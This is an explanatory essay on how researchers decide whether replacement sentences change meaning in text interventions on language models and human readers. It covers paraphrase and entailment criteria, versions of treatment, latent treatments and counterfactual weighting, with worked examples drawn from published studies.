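# Deciding Which Replacement Sentences Differ in Meaning When Intervening on Text

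## What it means to replace a sentence with one that means something else

An intervention on text is a deliberate change that a researcher makes to a text to see how the reader's response changes. The reader may be a person or a language model, a program that writes by continuing the text it has so far, piece by piece. Some researchers swap the patient's gender in a medical question and check whether a model picks a different diagnosis. Others replace one sentence in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer and check whether the answer changes. As in any controlled experiment, the aim is to vary one thing and keep everything else the same. This is hard with text because one meaning can be worded in many ways, and a model may react to the wording. To interpret the result, researchers need a rule for deciding which replacements change the meaning and which only reword the original.

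Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, followed a model as it worked out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was first heading for 20, since the number has five digits and each takes four bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. At the thirteenth sentence of its reasoning, the model started converting the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the correct answer rose sharply. Suppose that sentence was the original below, and an experimenter has four candidates to replace it.

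- The original: "Let me check this by converting the number to decimal."
- A reworded copy: "I'll verify that by turning the number into decimal form."
- A negation: "I don't need to check this by converting the number to decimal."
- A more specific version: "Let me check this by converting the number to decimal, starting with 6 × 16⁴."
- An unrelated sentence: "The area of a circle is π times the radius squared."

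The four replacements differ in how well they show what the original sentence did. The reworded copy starts the same conversion, so the experimenter learns almost nothing about the conversion from it. If the answers change anyway, the model is reacting to the wording. The negation removes the check but adds a refusal, and a model that has just written a refusal may continue differently from one that never raised the matter. The more specific version keeps the check and adds its opening step, so the comparison measures the effect of that step. The sentence about circles also removes the check, but the model would hardly have written it at that point, and a fall in accuracy might come from the interruption alone. The sentence "So the number has 20 bits", which the model was on course to write, is not on the list but may be the most useful candidate.

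### Terms

The alternative is the replacement sentence, and the outcome is whatever the experimenter measures afterwards. If "So the number has 20 bits" replaces the check, that sentence is the alternative and the model's final answer is the outcome. The model may still write the missing step a few sentences later, so an intervention does not always keep the old content out. For this reason, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) counts how many rewrites it takes before a sentence's content stays gone.

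Models choose their words partly at random, so the outcome is usually a spread of answers over many runs. A common way to compare two spreads is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$KL(P\|Q) = \sum_k P(k)\,\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

Here *k* runs over the possible answers, and the result is zero when *P* and *Q* are identical. Suppose 80% of runs with the original sentence end in "19" and 20% in "20", while after the replacement the shares are 40% and 60%. With the replaced condition as *P* and natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives about 0.33, so the order matters, and studies differ on it. Bogdan and colleagues put the replaced condition first, while *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) puts the unedited text first.

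A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence, produced by an encoder trained to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The encoder in *Thought Anchors* produces 384 numbers per sentence. Cosine similarity compares two lists by the angle between them. For example, with two-number lists, (1, 0) and (2, 0) score 1 because they point in the same direction, (1, 0) and (1, 1) score about 0.71, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0. No particular score separates sentences that mean the same thing from those that don't, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off, which Bogdan and colleagues set at 0.8.

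One sentence entails another when a reader who accepts the first would normally infer the second. Entailment may hold in one direction but not the other. *Paraphrasing, Textual Entailment, and Semantic Similarity Above Word Level* (Kovatchev, 2022) reproduces annotation guidelines in which "John bought a car from Mike" entails "John has a car", but not the reverse, since John may have acquired the car some other way. Many researchers count two sentences as meaning the same when each entails the other.

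Ordinary judgments of paraphrase are looser than that. Kovatchev and co-workers asked ten annotators per pair whether two sentences had approximately the same meaning and, separately, whether each entailed the other. Only 64% of the pairs that annotators called paraphrases were entailments in both directions. Another 28% held in one direction only, and annotators found no entailment in the remaining 8%. In one of those pairs, girls had a higher chance of a good education in one sentence and got one in the other. Some gap was likely because annotators were judging approximate sameness, but an experimenter who validates an entailment test against people's paraphrase judgments is comparing two different relations.

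### Kinds and degrees of sameness

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, distinguish a text's lexical form (its words), its syntactic form (its grammatical structure) and its semantic content (its meaning). "All kids receive the same education" and "All children receive the same education", a pair from Kovatchev's thesis, differ lexically but have the same syntax and meaning. "The same education is provided to all children" also changes the syntax but keeps the meaning. Replacing "kids" with "teachers" in the first sentence keeps the syntax but changes the meaning. Kuhn and colleagues add that lexically equivalent texts are also syntactically and semantically equivalent, but this is true only if the context stays fixed. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) gives the standard example of "bank", which means a financial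 institution to someone withdrawing money and the side of a river in other contexts.

Word overlap is a poor guide to whether two texts mean the same thing. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) collected cases where a standard word-overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, is badly wrong. "50–140 cm" and "0.5–1.4 m" are the same range but score 0. "NP is not equal to co-NP" and "P is not equal to NP" score 0.84, even though they are different claims about the difficulty of computing problems.

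Semantic equivalence comes in degrees. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) finds no universally accepted definition of a paraphrase, and the definitions it gathers range from "the same meaning" to sentences that appear in a similar context. In experiments on text, it helps to distinguish equivalence in truth conditions, equivalence in the present context, and equivalence for the task at hand.

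Two sentences have the same truth conditions when no possible situation makes one true and the other false. *Reluctant Paraphrase* puts this in terms of possible worlds, where a sentence's meaning is the set of worlds in which it is true. Two sentences are fully equivalent when these sets are the same. The paper's definition of a paraphrase requires only that one set lie inside the other, so the more specific version in the opening list counts as a paraphrase. Truth conditions can't distinguish one mathematical truth from another. "66666 in base 16 is 419,430" and "19 is a prime number" are both true in every possible world, so they have the same truth conditions, but nobody would call one a rewording of the other. The criterion therefore doesn't help with mathematics problems, which much of the work on models' reasoning uses.

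Sameness in context is a weaker standard than sameness in every context. The *Annotation Guidelines for the Turku Paraphrase Corpus* by Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues (2021) reserve the top label for Finnish pairs that can replace each other in every reasonable context, and give a lower one to pairs that match only where they occur. "I'll be there in half an hour" and "I will arrive in 30 minutes" get the top label. "The crime took place in February last year" and "The crime took place in February 2019" don't, because they mean the same thing only when said in 2020. In a subset drawn from film subtitles, *Quantitative Evaluation of Alternative Translations* (2021) reports 14,986 universal paraphrases and 24,757 context-dependent ones, so a researcher who used the stricter standard would lose more than half of these pairs.

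Whether two sentences count as the same for a task depends on what the experimenter wants from the text. If the question is which types of teachers are retiring the most, "secondary school" is as good an answer as "secondary school teachers", since the question already mentions teachers. Bulian and colleagues deliberately make this relation one-way, so an answer that adds relevant detail may replace one without it, but not the reverse. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) gives the model that judges equivalence different instructions for different material. For general text, a project that "might be completed" by Friday differs from one that "will be finished" by then. For mathematical solutions, segments match if they have the same mathematical content, however they are phrased. Under the mathematical rule, "The number has 20 bits" and "I think the number has 20 bits" would presumably match,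 which would not matter when studying correct answers but would ruin a study of how models express doubt.

A task can also count two texts as different when they have the same truth conditions. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), the rule for one mathematics dataset compares answers mostly as strings, so it treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. The paper acknowledges that this rule may mislabel equivalent forms. Tone is a less artificial example. Kanerva and colleagues separately flag pairs that share a meaning but differ in register, and an experiment on politeness would have to count those pairs as different.

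### What experimenters use the judgment for

The verdict "same" or "different" does three jobs in these experiments, and a mistake costs something different in each.

To find out what a sentence did, Bogdan and colleagues have the model write on from the point just before it 100 times, then compare the final answers with those from 100 runs that keep the sentence. Often the model writes much the same sentence again. These runs effectively keep the original, so the researchers drop them before comparing. In the invented example above, suppose half the rewritten sentences are near-copies with the original's effect. Leaving them in raises the share of correct answers after replacement from 40% to 60% and lowers the divergence from 0.38 to about 0.10. Mistaking near-copies for different sentences therefore makes an important sentence look unimportant. The opposite mistake throws away usable runs,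 and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when few differing sentences remain, for instance fewer than ten. It may also bias the comparison, because the discarded runs will tend to contain mild changes, leaving mostly drastic ones.

Researchers also need to check that a control edit kept the meaning. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed 14.1% of the time, so the gender swap had little effect beyond that of rewording. This comparison depends on the paraphrases keeping the meaning. If some of them made a symptom seem milder, the 14.1% is too high and could mask a real effect of gender. Yang and colleagues call their test conservative for this reason.

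Wrongly labeling a paraphrase as different in meaning biases the result in the opposite direction. A checker that rejects valid paraphrases will probably accept mostly those that change few words, and these change a model's answers less often. On one triage question, answer changes rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) altered by the paraphrases rose from 5% to 60%. If the control paraphrases change very little, a gender swap could look important when it is not. Yang and colleagues guard against this by matching the length of the two edits.

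In a study of consistency, wrongly treating two sentences as equivalent can make a model look less consistent than it is. *PSF-Med* (2026) collects 158 cases in which a medical model that reads images gave opposite answers to a question and its paraphrase, and takes an embedding similarity above 0.95 as ensuring that the two are equivalent. If the two questions in a pair differ in meaning, the study has recorded a reasonable change of answer as a fault. Findings of stability are less vulnerable to this error. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), paraphrasing the value-laden phrases in clinical cases left models' decisions about as steady as asking again did, while reversing the ethical content changed them sharply. Paraphrases that had drifted in meaning would have tended to make the decisions less steady, so a lax check for equivalence is a poor explanation for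 the stability.

The hardest task is to certify that an edit changed its target attribute, the aspect of meaning under study, and nothing else. A single overall judgment of whether two texts differ in meaning is not enough to establish this. Some texts can't be edited this way. For example, it is impossible to change the sex of a patient with prostate cancer and keep the rest of the case intact, and the medical vignettes that Yang and colleagues re-analysed exclude such conditions.

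Wrongly judging that two sentences mean the same thing is most harmful here, because the experimenter then attributes an effect to the target attribute when something else caused it. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested how easily this happens when an experiment is supposed to vary only style. He made one change of commitment in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent", and asked four language models whether the meaning had stayed the same. When nothing else changed, GLM 5.3 Flash approved none of 74 passages. When the surrounding prose was also rewritten, it approved 18 of 78, and Gemma 4 31B approved 61 of 77. One model approved a rewrite even though it noted the shift from "often" to "always", which it called minor. The rewriting often introduced other possible shifts in meaning, which makes the approvals harder to defend.

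Wrongly judging that a rewrite differs in meaning mostly reduces the number of usable cases. With a checklist of things to verify, the GLM judge approved none of the altered passages, but it also rejected 8 of 77 that differed from the source only by a heading. If a judge rejects thorough rewrites more often than light ones, the experiment ends up testing mainly light edits, even if it is described more broadly.

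Because of these risks, the two uses need different cut-offs. Someone removing near-copies should label doubtful pairs "same" and drop them, while someone certifying paraphrases should label those pairs "different" and drop them. The published cut-offs fit this pattern. Bogdan and colleagues would discard a pair that scores 0.9 as a copy, while *PSF-Med* would reject it as a paraphrase, though scores from different encoders are not exactly comparable.

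## Stating which difference in meaning the experiment is about

Texts can differ in meaning in many ways, so describing an edit as "different in meaning" is incomplete until the researcher says which difference matters. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model recommends hospital admission at different rates for men and women. She starts from an invented vignette, "The patient is 54 and has had chest pain for two hours", and makes a female and a male copy. She could mark the patient's gender in at least three ways.

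- A pronoun: "She takes no medication" or "He takes no medication".
- A label: "Patient gender: female" or "Patient gender: male".
- A name: "Emily Carter is 54" or "Brian Carter is 54".

Each pair changes the gender, but may change something else too. The label puts gender on its own line, which could suggest that it matters to the question. The pronoun is easy to overlook. First names also hint at ethnicity and social class, so two names rarely differ only in gender. Yang and colleagues point out that the edit specifies exactly which tokens change, but not how the model's interpretation of the prompt changes.

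### Versions of treatment

Statisticians who study medical treatments know this problem as multiple versions of treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of surgery. If a hospital has three surgeons who are not equally skilled, a patient's survival may depend on who operates, and "surgery" is one treatment with three versions. A researcher who speaks of *the* outcome under surgery is assuming that the version makes no difference:

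$$Y_j(a,k) = Y_j(a,k') \quad \text{for all } j,\ a,\ k \text{ and } k'$$

Here $Y_j(a,k)$ is the outcome that person *j* would have after receiving treatment *a* in version *k*. The assumption is usually called treatment variation irrelevance. In the vignette experiment, *j* is a case, *a* is the patient's gender and *k* is the wording that conveys it. The assumption then means that "she", "female" and "Emily" would all lead the model to the same recommendation. Models answer partly at random, so a weaker form is more suitable, in which the wordings need only produce the same distribution of answers. *Versions of Treatment* (Lundberg, 2019), a set of lecture slides, describes this form.

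The assumption can hold for one outcome and fail for another. The wording of the patient's gender might change the length of the model's explanation without affecting whether it recommends admission. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds, since patients in a randomized trial of surgery still have different surgeons.

The experimenter also has to decide which wordings are versions of one treatment. Hasegawa, Deshpande and colleagues (2018), in *Causal inference with two versions of treatment*, use "versions" for treatments that differ in ways the investigator can see but doubts are relevant. Branded Advil and generic ibuprofen are versions of one treatment, while ibuprofen and aspirin are competing treatments. By this standard, "she" and "female" are versions of the same treatment. "The patient is pregnant" also tells the reader that the patient is female, but it is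 a different treatment because nobody would expect it to leave a medical recommendation unchanged. Names fall between these two cases.

When the assumption fails, "the effect of the patient's gender" depends on the wording used to convey gender. Suppose that, compared with the male equivalent, the female label raises the share of runs that recommend admission by 10 percentage points, the female pronoun raises it by 2, and the female name lowers it by 6. A researcher could report any of these as the effect of gender, so the effect is ill-defined until she says which wording she means.

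Epidemiologists disagree about how much this matters. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* describes an argument by Hernán and Taubman about body weight. Exercise and liposuction can both lower a person's body mass index to 20, but they may affect mortality differently, so the effect of "having an index of 20" is too vague to estimate. The paper objects that by this standard obesity, high blood pressure and being male could no longer count as causes, although epidemiologists have long studied such states successfully. Lundberg's slides present another objection, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that a correct diagram of what causes what already implies that there are no hidden versions, and that any vagueness means the diagram is not detailed enough. The dispute has limited practical importance for experiments on text, because the researcher writes the edit herself and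 can report it exactly. The remaining doubt is whether a result about "she" and "he" extends to gender in general.

### Narrowing, varying or averaging

Yang and colleagues draw three remedies from VanderWeele and Hernan. Researchers can narrow the intervention until the differences between its versions no longer matter, vary the wording and show that the effect is stable, or define the effect as an average over the versions.

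Lundberg illustrates narrowing with a question from an essay by Hernán, "Does drinking water kill?", which refers to the London cholera epidemic of 1854. Step by step, the question becomes whether one swig from the Broad Street pump, taken between August 31 and September 10, kills a person who doesn't start rehydration treatment, compared with drinking only from other pumps. Hernán advises continuing "until no meaningful vagueness remains", though Lundberg adds that some vagueness is unavoidable in social science. For the vignette, the narrowed question might be what happens when "he" replaces "she" in the second sentence. That effect is well defined, but it is the effect of changing a pronoun. VanderWeele and Hernán make a similar point about surgery, where a patient who can't choose the surgeon needs to know the effect of surgery in general.

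Varying the wording tests whether the narrow result extends further. Hasegawa and colleagues offer a way to report such a test, which they apply to a comparison of 591 men who had played high school football with men who had not. Assuming that football had the same effect on everyone, their interval for that effect ran from 0.31 fewer to 0.10 more words recalled on a memory test at around age 65. Some of the controls had played no sport and others had played a non-collision sport such as baseball, so the researchers report a second interval meant to cover both effects if the two kinds of control differ. If the intervals lead to different conclusions, the result depends on assuming that the two kinds are equivalent. The researchers also don't treat a failure to detect a difference between the kinds of control as proof that there is none. This caution applies to text too, since an experiment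 with 50 vignettes per wording could easily miss a difference of a few points. The researchers' method is for numerical outcomes with a constant effect, so it would need adapting for changes of answer.

An average over versions is well defined even when the versions differ, but it depends on the weights. In the admission example, equal weights for label, pronoun and name give an average effect of 2 points. If 80% of the vignettes use the label and 10% use each of the others, the average is 7.6 points. If 80% use the name and 10% use each of the others, the average is −3.6 points, so the apparent bias reverses direction. These weights are part of the counterfactual distribution, which gives the probability that the experimenter draws each alternative.

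VanderWeele and Hernan show that a randomized trial can estimate an average effect even when nobody records which version each person received. They warn that "treatment is on average better than control" always refers to the current way of assigning versions. A rarely used version of the control might be better than every version of the treatment. Yoshikawa and Kawano (2026), in *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, add that an average can hide a harmful version, and they develop a method for comparing versions that nobody recorded. The method relies on strong assumptions that link the statistical groups it finds to real differences in treatment. Researchers who edit text can usually avoid this difficulty, because they can save every wording and report the effect of each one separately.

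The weights can also come from outside the experiment. VanderWeele and Hernan discuss two ways of making everyone exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. One raises everyone below that level to exactly 30 minutes. The other gives each of those people a duration drawn from similar people who already exercise at least that much. Swapping one pronoun resembles the first, since it is about the smallest edit that changes the gender. Drawing wordings from real notes about male and female patients resembles the second, and is the better choice if the conclusion is meant to apply to such notes. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives an example of how the mix of versions can shift. Mothers who start breastfeeding because a trial assigned them to may continue for a different length of time, or supplement more often, than mothers who chose it.

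### Assigning texts at random does not assign the feature at random

Political scientists face the same problem when they show texts to people. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) imagine an experiment in which people read one of 100 descriptions of a political candidate and rate the candidate. The researcher wants to know whether mentioning military service raises the ratings, rather than how any particular description affects them. She needs a codebook function, a rule that assigns each text a 1 if it mentions military service and a 0 if it doesn't. Military service is then a latent treatment, a feature she can change only by changing the text.

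Many wordings get the same code but may have different effects. "The candidate served in the military" gets a 1, and so does a longer text that adds "The candidate was dishonorably discharged." Egami and colleagues therefore need to assume that texts with the same code get the same average response from readers. The example of the discharged candidate shows how easily this assumption fails. They call it sufficiency, and it is closely related to treatment variation irrelevance.

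*Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer, 2023) shows why randomization doesn't solve this. Suppose the negative campaign advertisements in an experiment also tend to tell people where to vote. Random assignment makes the people who see negative advertisements similar to those who see positive ones, but the advertisements still differ in both respects. If turnout rises, the researcher can't tell whether the negativity or the information about where to vote was responsible. Fong and Grimmer call this problem aliasing. To attribute the effect to negativity, the researcher has to assume that no other feature that varies with it affects turnout.

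Even without aliasing, an experiment with one text per condition shows only the feature's effect in that text. To generalize, the researcher must also assume that the effect doesn't depend on the rest of the text. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text-based treatments published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019. Of the 29 survey experiments, 66% were open to aliasing and 97% used a single text per condition.

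Their own solution is to write many texts for each condition, then measure the texts' other features and adjust for them. They did this in an experiment on support for protesters in Hong Kong, which varied whether the text mentioned earlier legal commitments by the United States. Mentioning the commitments increased support in both runs of the experiment. An experimenter with a language model can easily use many texts, since the model can read thousands of vignettes.

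Researchers should also settle the codebook before they estimate the effect. The published version of *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami et al., 2022) shows that if researchers develop the categories from the same data they use to estimate the effect, another random assignment could have produced different categories, and the estimates would no longer be comparable. The paper recommends developing the codebook on one part of the data and estimating effects on the rest. Someone who decides what counts as "expressing doubt" after seeing which sentences changed a model's answer runs the same risk.

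A codebook describes what is in the text, which may not be what the reader takes from it. Fong and Grimmer deliberately define the treatment by the text alone, so a reader who overlooks the candidate's military service has still received the treatment. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, define the treatment by what the reader perceives, and assume that the label on the text matches this perception. They consider this assumption reasonable when particular words define the treatment, such as "loved" and "hated" in a product review.

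The writer's and the reader's perspectives lead to different conclusions when the model does not read the text as the writer meant it. If a researcher inserts "Hmm, let me see" to express doubt but the model treats it as filler, the model's answers may not change. The experiment would then correctly show, from the writer's perspective, that adding the phrase has no effect, but it would not show how the model responds to text that it does treat as doubtful. The perspectives also differ when a writer follows an instruction. Someone asked to make a review positive may also shorten it or mention different details, so the effect of the instruction includes the effects of those changes.

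### Separating a feature from the text around it

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) distinguishes the natural effect of a feature, which includes the effects of other features that tend to occur with it, from the isolated effect, which is the effect of the feature alone. Its example is humor in film scripts, which tends to occur with optimism. Suppose that humor adds 1 point to a script's rating and optimism adds 2, and that 80% of humorous scripts are optimistic but only 30% of the others are. Humorous scripts then get ratings that are 1 + 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 2 points higher on average, so the natural effect is 2 points and the isolated effect is 1. A studio choosing between finished scripts would want to know the natural effect, while a writer thinking of adding jokes would want to know the isolated one.

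Lin and colleagues divide each text into focal language, which carries the feature under study, and non-focal language, which is everything else. Writing *Y*(1, *c*) for the response to a text with the feature and non-focal language *c*, and *Y*(0, *c*) for the response to the same text without it, the isolated effect is

$$\tau^* = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P^*}\left[\,Y(1,c) - Y(0,c)\,\right]$$

averaged over readers as well. The distribution $P^*$ determines which surrounding texts count and how much. It could cover all the texts in the collection, or only the surroundings of texts that have the feature. The choice matters when the effect depends on the surroundings, for example if jokes improve optimistic scripts but spoil gloomy ones.

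In collections of existing texts, the same surroundings almost never appear both with and without the feature, so the effect has to be estimated with a statistical model. Lin and colleagues first summarize the non-focal language as a list of numbers. One model predicts the reader's response from this summary and whether the feature is present. Another uses the summary to estimate the probability *p* that the text has the feature, and texts whose feature is unexpected in their surroundings then get more weight. The combined estimate is correct on average if at least one model is right and the summary leaves out nothing important.

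They assess a summary in two ways. Fidelity, written σ², is the average squared error in predicting the response. Overlap, written ν², is the average squared weight and shows whether texts with and without the feature are comparable. Smaller values are better for both. When the effect is an average over the whole collection, a text with the feature gets a weight of 1/*p* and one without it gets −1/(1 − *p*). The average squared weight at a given *p* is therefore 1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*). This equals 4 when *p* is 0.5 but about 101 when *p* is 0.99, because the few texts without the feature then dominate the estimate.

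Improving one measure often makes the other worse. A detailed summary predicts responses well, but it may also reveal whether the text has the feature, which pushes *p* towards 0 or 1. Lin and colleagues show that the error from omitted information is at most σν multiplied by two quantities, which describe how much that information would improve the two models. The researcher can't measure these quantities and has to propose values for them. To compare summaries, Lin and colleagues use the robustness value, which is the size of the estimated effect divided by σν. The larger it is, the more information could be missing before the sign of the effect is in doubt.

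They first tested the method on Amazon reviews. They generated the number of "helpful" votes from ten categories of words, so they knew the true effect of each category. They then estimated the effect of one category, and the estimates moved closer to the truth as they increased the number of other categories in the summary from two to nine. Fidelity improved, overlap worsened, and the robustness value rose. This shows that the method works when the summary can contain everything that affects the outcome, which is an unusually favorable situation.

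A harder test used Reddit posts by people who had taken one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the person had lost more than 5% of their body weight, and a clinical trial supplied the true effect. Lin and colleagues tried summaries ranging from word categories to embeddings. Most gave estimates in the right direction, and the closest estimate came from a method that builds interpretable categories on top of embeddings. However, every 95% confidence interval included both the true effect and zero, so the test can't establish which summary is best. One high-dimensional embedding had much worse overlap than any other summary. Reducing it to 200 dimensions improved the overlap and brought its estimate within the confidence interval of the trial's result.

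### Controls that contain the treatment

Neubrander and colleagues argue that poor overlap often results from how researchers construct the summary. Take the reviews "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!", where the feature is positive sentiment and the outcome is whether a reader buys the product. The researcher should control for the type of product, since books and films may differ both in sales and in how positive their reviews are. But an embedding of the whole review also encodes "loved" and "hated", which are the treatment itself. Controlling for the embedding then means looking for positive and negative reviews with the same sentiment, and there are none. *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) had raised the same problem a year earlier.

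The paper proves a limit on how much overlap can remain. If the best possible classifier can predict the feature from the summary with an error rate of *R*, then at most *R*/α of the texts have a probability *p* between α and 1 − α. For example, with an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of texts have a *p* between 0.1 and 0.9. The rest, at least 90%, have few comparable texts with the opposite feature value. A more powerful embedding can therefore make the estimate worse.

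Neubrander and colleagues remove the words that define the treatment before they compute the summary, which leaves "I [MASK] this book!" and "I [MASK] this movie!" Erasing everything in the embedding that predicts sentiment would also remove the type of product, which is a legitimate control. They prove that removing the words preserves overlap if the remaining text reveals nothing about the treatment beyond what the legitimate controls reveal. Deleting the words suits methods that only count words. For language models, they replace the words with a mask during training, which keeps the word order but loses the guarantee, because the positions of the masks may reveal the treatment.

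In their simulations, where they knew the true effect, masking improved overlap and gave more stable, less biased estimates than using the full text. The evidence is strongest for treatments that a list of words can define. Masking politeness or confidence would be harder, because these can depend on the phrasing of a whole sentence.

The argument also applies to the weight-loss experiment, where Lin and colleagues treated the whole Reddit post as non-focal language, although the posts mention the drugs. They masked the drug names, together with body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss", only to test what happens when a summary loses important information. If Neubrander and colleagues are right, masking the drug names alone might have improved the estimates. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) takes another approach, in which a language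 model produces the texts and the researcher derives the controls from the model's internal representation of them.

An experimenter who writes both members of a pair doesn't need a statistical model to make the surrounding text match. But if she checks the edit by comparing the embeddings of the female and male vignettes, the score still mixes the intended change of gender with any accidental changes. It would be more informative to mask the gender words in both vignettes and compare the remaining text.

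### What a well-stated contrast names

A contrast is clear enough to test when the researcher has specified the target attribute, what stays fixed, and which wordings are allowed. The table gives two invented examples, one for the patient vignette and one for a sentence in a model's reasoning.

| | Patient's gender | Expression of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Target attribute | Whether the text presents the patient as female or male | Whether the sentence expresses doubt about the result just reached |
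| Held fixed | Age, symptoms, medical history, the question and the answer options | The result itself and any next step the sentence proposes |
| Admissible wordings | Pronouns in half of the cases and labels in the other half, but no names | "The result is 20, but I'm not sure" and "The result may be 20", equally often, each compared with "The result is 20" |

The target attribute needs a definition that someone else could apply, and the attribute may be a matter of degree. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, suggest scoring formality as the proportion of raters who would call a text formal. The definition may have to change between collections of text. Egami and colleagues note that a codebook for right-wing populism would have to cover different things in American and British newspapers. Likewise, two models may express doubt with different phrases,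 so a list compiled from one could miss most of the other's.

What to hold fixed depends on the purpose of the experiment. Wibisono and Wang describe an instructor who wants to write a course description that attracts more students. She can make the description more direct or less formal, but she can't turn a course on Bayesian statistics into one on organic chemistry. They therefore keep the content fixed and search only among changes of style. An experiment on which courses students prefer would vary the content and keep the style fixed.

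The list of admissible wordings is needed for cases that the other two entries don't settle. For example, "Let me check whether the result is 20" can express doubt, but it also proposes a next step. If the model then corrects its answer, the proposal to check could be the reason. A researcher who includes this wording is studying doubt and checking together, and should define the target attribute to include both.

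## Choosing where the alternative sentences come from

After stating the contrast, the experimenter needs actual sentences to put in the original's place. Several sentences usually fit the description, and they may lead to different outcomes. The measured effect of the original sentence *s* is therefore its distance from an average:

$$\text{effect}(s) = Y(s) - \sum_t q(t)\,Y(t)$$

Here $Y(s)$ is the average outcome when the text contains *s*, *t* runs over the alternatives, and $q(t)$ is the probability of drawing *t* under the counterfactual distribution *q*. Every method of producing alternatives implies a choice of *q*, even if the researcher never writes the probabilities down. For example, writing a single alternative by hand gives that sentence a probability of 1.

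Suppose a model reads an invented case summary and returns a verdict. When the summary contains "The witness was certain", the chance of a guilty verdict is 0.60. The table shows three alternative sentences and two ways of weighting them.

| Alternative | Chance of a guilty verdict | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The witness was unsure" | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "The witness was lying" | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 |
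| "The witness was certain and had a video" | 0.90 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average over the alternatives | | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Effect of the original | | +0.24 | −0.25 |

The original sentence makes a guilty verdict more likely under the first weighting and less likely under the second. Both results are correct, because the original is stronger evidence than a doubtful witness but weaker than a witness with a video.

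It is debatable whether the third alternative should count as different, because it entails the original. It is different under a test that requires paraphrases to entail each other, since the original doesn't mention a video. The looser definition in *Reluctant Paraphrase* counts it as a paraphrase. The target attribute is a better guide than either test. If the experimenter wants to know what the witness's certainty contributes, the third alternative is unsuitable because it keeps the certainty and adds evidence. Dropping it from the second weighting leaves only "unsure", and the effect becomes +0.20. If the experimenter wants to compare this summary with others a prosecutor might have written, the third alternative belongs in the set.

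*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) defines the effect of changing a concept in almost the same way, as the expected output over counterfactual texts minus the output on the original. An experiment on many texts also needs weights for the surrounding text, and Lin and colleagues' distribution $P^*$ provides them.

### Asking people to edit the text

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) sampled 2,500 film reviews and gave each one to two crowd workers. The workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Some changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Others put a word of praise in sarcastic quotation marks, or turned "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic". The researchers read every revised review and rejected about 2% because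 the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam.

On average, both workers changed only 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them changed. This overlap fell from 41.6% in the shortest reviews to 16.2% in the longest. Much of *q* therefore depends on the individual editor, even with the instruction to edit minimally. The researchers kept one of the revised reviews at random.

Editors also have habits, and *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that workers who rely on simple patterns may change only some of the features that convey sentiment. For example, if an editor raises the star rating but leaves in a complaint about the acting, the comparison will probably understate the effect of sentiment. In *CORE* (2022), editors who saw related sentences retrieved by a search relied less on negation and antonyms. An editor with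 the negation habit would change the witness sentence to "The witness was not certain" and would not think of "lying".

Abraham and colleagues used more specific instructions. Crowd workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change their treatment of the food, service, ambiance or noise, which produced a collection of 15,089 texts. One of the paper's toy examples is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", which gets 4 stars. If the lobster is terrible instead, the rating falls to 2, but if the review doesn't mention the lobster, it falls only to 3. In the real reviews, replacing praise of the food with criticism lowered readers' ratings by 1.84 stars on average, while removing the praise lowered them by 1.02. The measured effect of praising the food therefore depends on whether the alternative is criticism or no mention of the food.

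Five other workers checked each edit, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that it had achieved its goal. But some edits were large. On a scale from 0 (identical text) to 1 (completely different text), the edit distances clustered around 0.28 and 0.77. An edit that replaces most of a review may well change more than what it says about the food.

Researchers can also reuse existing text. To approximate how a review would read if the food had been bad, Abraham and colleagues picked another customer's review that criticized the food but gave the same opinions on the other three aspects. The match is crude because the two reviews may describe different restaurants in different styles. Yet it predicted how a classifier would respond to the human edits at least as well as the more elaborate explanation methods they tested.

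Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that small edits produce simplistic changes. They instead generate looser rewrites with more varied language. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers, which is a good reason to use them as training data. In an experiment, however, every additional change is another possible explanation for the result.

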